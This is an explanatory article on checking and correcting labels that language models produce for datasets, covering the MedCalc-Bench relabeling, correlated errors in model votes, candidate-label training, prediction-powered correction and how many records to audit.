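MedCalc-Bench is a public test of whether a language model can read a patient's case description and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of returning to hospital. To produce the test's labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts that each score requires, and a script calculated the score from them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,047 test labels in three phases.

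In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the case description, the label and the facts that GPT-4 had extracted, and it could search the web for the scoring rules. It checked each label five times and marked 279 labels (26.6%) as wrong in at least four of the five runs. A physician chose seven of these from his own specialty and agreed with all seven criticisms. Some errors were misreadings, as when GPT-4 seemed to confuse hemoglobin with albumin. Others came from the scripts, one of which counted part of a coma score twice. In a third group, the question had no valid answer, as when it asked for a high blood sugar correction for a patient whose blood sugar was low.

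In the second phase, the same model recalculated each score without seeing the original label. The researchers generally kept a new label if at least four of five runs agreed, which produced labels for 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new score differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model concluded that the score couldn't be calculated. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set. Both phases used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their similar totals don't show that they flagged the same labels, though Ye and colleagues find the similarity reassuring.

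Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 cases, with one physician per case. The researchers drew these cases from the 286 disagreements in the second phase, not from the 279 audit flags, and favored the largest disagreements. The physician's answer matched the new label in 37 cases and the original label in 10. The new labels are clearly better on disputed cases, but about a quarter of those checked still contradicted the physician.

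To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases scored by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 points |
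| 887 cases with recomputed labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 points |

Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' cases. On three related medical tests, the copy trained on recomputed labels scored about one point higher than the other.

The 13.5-point gap equals about seven of the 50 answers. The published 95% interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow for such a small test and seems to reflect variation between saved versions of each model. The researchers also picked cases where the two sets of labels disagreed most, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary cases. The 887-case test is larger, but it counts the second copy as correct when it repeats Gemini's mistakes.

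Some of the gain may also come from learning when not to answer. Of the new training labels, 5.7% were marked as scores that couldn't be calculated, while the original labels always contained an answer. Both copies took the same kind of text as input as the labeler did, so they could learn its errors directly. An image model might gain less from the same correction.

The original labels also made other models look worse than they were. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected labels, although some of that rise could come from errors they share with Gemini.

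### Relabeling where a model and a dataset disagree

An earlier study, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), used the same idea on ordinary language datasets. The researchers asked four language models, using four prompts each, whether one text was factually consistent with another, and averaged the models' probabilities. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets, and two experts judged those where the models' answer differed from the dataset's label, without seeing either answer.

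The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and the experts found 6.2% to 21.2% of all labels wrong. Slightly under half of the disputed labels were wrong, rising to more than two-thirds when the models' average probability was above 95%. The experts didn't review labels that the models agreed with, so the true error rates may be higher.

Nahum and colleagues also removed or reversed disputed labels in the training data without consulting experts. This improved a small classifier by up to 4% when the models were very confident. Removing or reversing labels at random did not help. Reversing worked better than removing at high confidence, probably because it kept more training data.

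Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the models under test. DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth of nine. Its AUC dropped from 0.84 to 0.80, while GPT-4's rose from 0.81 to 0.93. As described in the simulation section, this is expected when a model has learned the errors in its test labels. But the experts corrected only labels that conflicted with language models' answers, which gives language models an advantage.

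*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports a similar check on hospital data. A manual review of radiation oncology records found that about 7.5% of the routine test data were wrong.

Expert time goes further if reviewers start with the labels most likely to be wrong, but a model's stated confidence is a weak guide. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used clinicians' earlier corrections instead. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided whether each change of drugs began a new stage of treatment. For each decision, the method estimates the chance of an error as

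(*e* + 4π) / (*n* + 4)

where *n* is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have already reviewed and *e* is the number they overturned. The starting estimate π depends on how consistently clinicians decide that kind of change. If π is 0.3 and clinicians have overturned three of six similar decisions, the estimate is 4.2/10, or 42%.

In simulated reviews, clinicians had to check 44.6% of patients to leave no more than 5% of the group with an uncorrected error. They had to check 62.2% when they followed the model's stated confidence and 81.9% when they picked patients at random. The model had rated 96% of its decisions at least 8 out of 10, so its confidence barely distinguished correct decisions from incorrect ones. Errors were concentrated in changes involving a stem cell transplant, which made up 8.7% of decisions but 34% of errors.

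Automatic rules can catch some mistakes without expert review. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) tested a language model on ultrasound reports about endometriosis. Most of the model's errors in dates and measurements were ones that such rules detect, such as a wrong format. Only 77.3% of its categories were correct, and the rules can't detect a wrong category because it is still a valid value.

### Mistakes that survive a vote

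A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most of the models get that case right. This is why the three-model vote in the CT-RATE audit removed few errors, and recent measurements suggest that models often make the same mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, could choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If two models each erred independently on 8% of cases, both would be wrong on 0.64%. These models erred together on about 5% of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

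The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent models:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For three models and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. The three models' vote was 93.3% accurate, compared with an average of about 92% for a single model.

Adding more models to a vote doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. By the same formula, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them. The vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate.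 Giving more weight to the more accurate models made little difference. The questions deliberately included many on which people disagree, so clear-cut labels should produce fewer shared errors.

Models that are wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
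- On questions about images, two models that were both wrong agreed with each other in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% by chance (*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026)).
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

These tests measured judgment or knowledge, not label extraction. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) comes closest to testing extraction. It used three models from different companies to find planned actions in clinical notes, such as a repeat blood test. A trained computer-science student then checked a sample and upheld 88.4% of the labels on which all three models agreed and 60.4% of the disputed ones. The student saw the models' label first, which may have raised both figures.

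Agreement between the models was a much less reliable sign of accuracy for timing. The models agreed on when an action should happen in about 90% of cases, but only 45% of the times they recorded were correct. All three tended to supply a time when the note gave none. A radiology labeler makes the same kind of error when it infers pneumonia from "opacity" and fever, and other models could easily make it too.

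Voting can still help when the models work differently. Park and colleagues combined large language models with trained BERT classifiers to sort incidental findings, and the vote scored an average F1 of 0.902, higher than any single model. The BERT classifiers missed more findings that needed follow-up than the language models did, but raised fewer false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found that strong commercial models made few of the same errors as small open-weight ones, but a vote across both groups was the most accurate on only one of their two datasets.

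Developers can also accept only labels on which nearly all models agree. In *Beyond human gold standards*, this raised accuracy to almost 100% on a task with research abstracts, but left more of them without a label. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems.

Low agreement between models doesn't always mean that their labels are wrong. In *From API to Action*, four models extracted details from reports of clinical trials. They agreed less than half the time on which part of the body a treatment targeted, but experts who checked their answers found them at least 93.7% accurate on average. Much of the disagreement was about wording. Human review was most needed for the rare mistakes that all four models made.

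### Asking the labeler for several candidates

A labeler that must give one answer may choose the wrong one of two similar categories. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 for every label that might apply and let a small student model choose among them during training.

Suppose the labeler gives a question two candidate labels, "location" and "entity". Training starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. If the student later gives "location" a probability of 0.6, "entity" 0.2 and all other labels 0.2, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The student can distinguish the candidates because it has learned from clearer examples elsewhere in the data. The method also sets aside cases where the student gives the highest probability to a label outside the candidates, and uses the student's own label if its confidence later becomes very high.

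On a set of questions with six possible categories, GPT-3.5's single answer was right 71% of the time. Its lists of candidate labels, which averaged 1.7 labels per question, included the right answer 89% of the time. The next table gives the student model's accuracy on human-labeled test data for all six tasks.

| Task | Trained on single labels | Trained on candidates | Trained on human labels |
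|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 81.0% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| Disease in a medical abstract | 63.5% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| Type of encyclopedia entry | 97.6% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| News topic | 88.3% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Role of a sentence in a medical abstract | 67.7% | 70.6% | 84.5% |
| Purpose of a banking query | 72.4% | 76.0% | 93.3% |

On average, using candidate labels closed about a quarter of the gap between single labels and human labels, but this required letting the student choose among the candidates. When training weighted all candidates equally, accuracy was 82.5% on question types and 71.4% on banking queries, and the banking result was slightly worse than with single labels.

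Xia and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited data, a student that learns from the teacher's two most likely labels can classify every training case correctly if, within each true class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. A student that learns only from the top label needs the correct label to lead by a certain margin. For example, if 45% of location questions carry the label "location" and 40% carry "entity", the five-point lead is enough for the first student but may not be enough for the second.

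The proof treats the language model as a simpler classifier and assumes that error rates depend only on the true class. It therefore doesn't cover a labeler that misses every healed fracture but few fresh ones. The method is also of little use for yes-or-no labels, because two candidates would include both possible answers. It is better suited to long lists of possible labels, such as the failure modes of a wind turbine.

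### Correcting an estimate with a small expert sample

Researchers who need an accurate count more than accurate individual labels can use a small random sample of expert labels to measure the labeler's average error, then subtract it from the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this approach, called prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023.

Suppose a language model reads 100,000 reports and marks 12% as positive for fracture. Experts read a random 1,000 of them. The model had marked 120 of these as positive. The experts reject 30 of the 120 and find 10 fractures that the model missed, so their own count is 100, or 10%. The corrected estimate for the whole archive is

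12% + (10% − 12%) = 10%

The 95% interval is about 8.8% to 11.2%. Using only the 1,000 expert labels would also give an estimate of 10%, but with a wider interval of 8.1% to 11.9%. Without the model's labels, the experts would have to read about 2,270 reports to get an interval as narrow as the first.

Correction of this kind saves fewer expert labels when the labeler is less accurate. Kohli also cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can save more than half of the expert labels when the labels are used to test a model at least as capable as the labeler.

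Design-based supervised learning makes a similar correction. It lets researchers give records different chances of selection, as long as they know each record's chance.

Both methods correct statistics but do not by themselves repair a trained classifier. In the example, roughly 3,000 of the 12,000 positive labels are wrong, but the calculation doesn't show which ones, so a classifier trained on the archive would still learn from the wrong labels. The sample provides the two error rates needed for the score correction in the theory section, but that correction works only if the errors are random within each class.

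The experts in the example read reports, not images, so the corrected 10% is the share of reports that mention a fracture rather than the share of patients who had one.

### How many records to audit, and which ones

An audit can't reveal errors on a subtype of record if the sample contains no examples of that subtype. If a subtype makes up a share *p* of the records, a random sample of *n* records includes at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a subtype that makes up 1% of the records, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

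| Share of records | Random records needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If healed fractures appear in 1% of records and the labeler misses 60% of them, a sample needs 498 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. Experts might dismiss a single error as a slip, so a sample may need to include several. Even if the labeler misses every healed fracture, it takes 628 records to have a 95% chance of including at least three.

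Experts can find more errors for the same effort by checking disputed labels, as in the CT-RATE audit. They can also check cases from a known subtype, or reports with difficult wording such as "old deformity" or "cannot be excluded". But the error rate in such a sample can't be used as the error rate of the whole dataset.

Suppose two labelers disagree on 500 of 10,000 records. Experts check a random 200 of the disputed records and find that the first labeler was wrong on 120. They also check a random 200 of the other 9,500 and find four errors. That makes 124 errors in 400 records, compared with about 20 if they had checked 400 records at random from the whole dataset.

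The raw rate of 31% is far too high, because half of the sample came from the disputed 5%. To estimate the overall rate, the experts have to weight each group by its true size:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%

Nearly 40% of the estimated errors are in records on which the labelers agreed, so a review of disputes alone would miss them. This part of the estimate is also the least certain, because four errors in 200 records are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. A team that wants to both find and measure errors should therefore check many of the agreed records too. If the agreed records have no chance of being selected, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

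The 50 MedCalc-Bench cases show how hard it is to reweight a targeted sample afterwards. The physicians contradicted the original label in 80% of them, but the 50 were among the most disputed cases in the test set. In an appendix, Ye and colleagues estimate the average error across the whole benchmark by treating the 50 as representative of all 286 disputed cases and assuming that the original and recomputed labels agree to within 5% on the other 761. But 160 of those 761 have no recomputed label, because the five runs disagreed too much.
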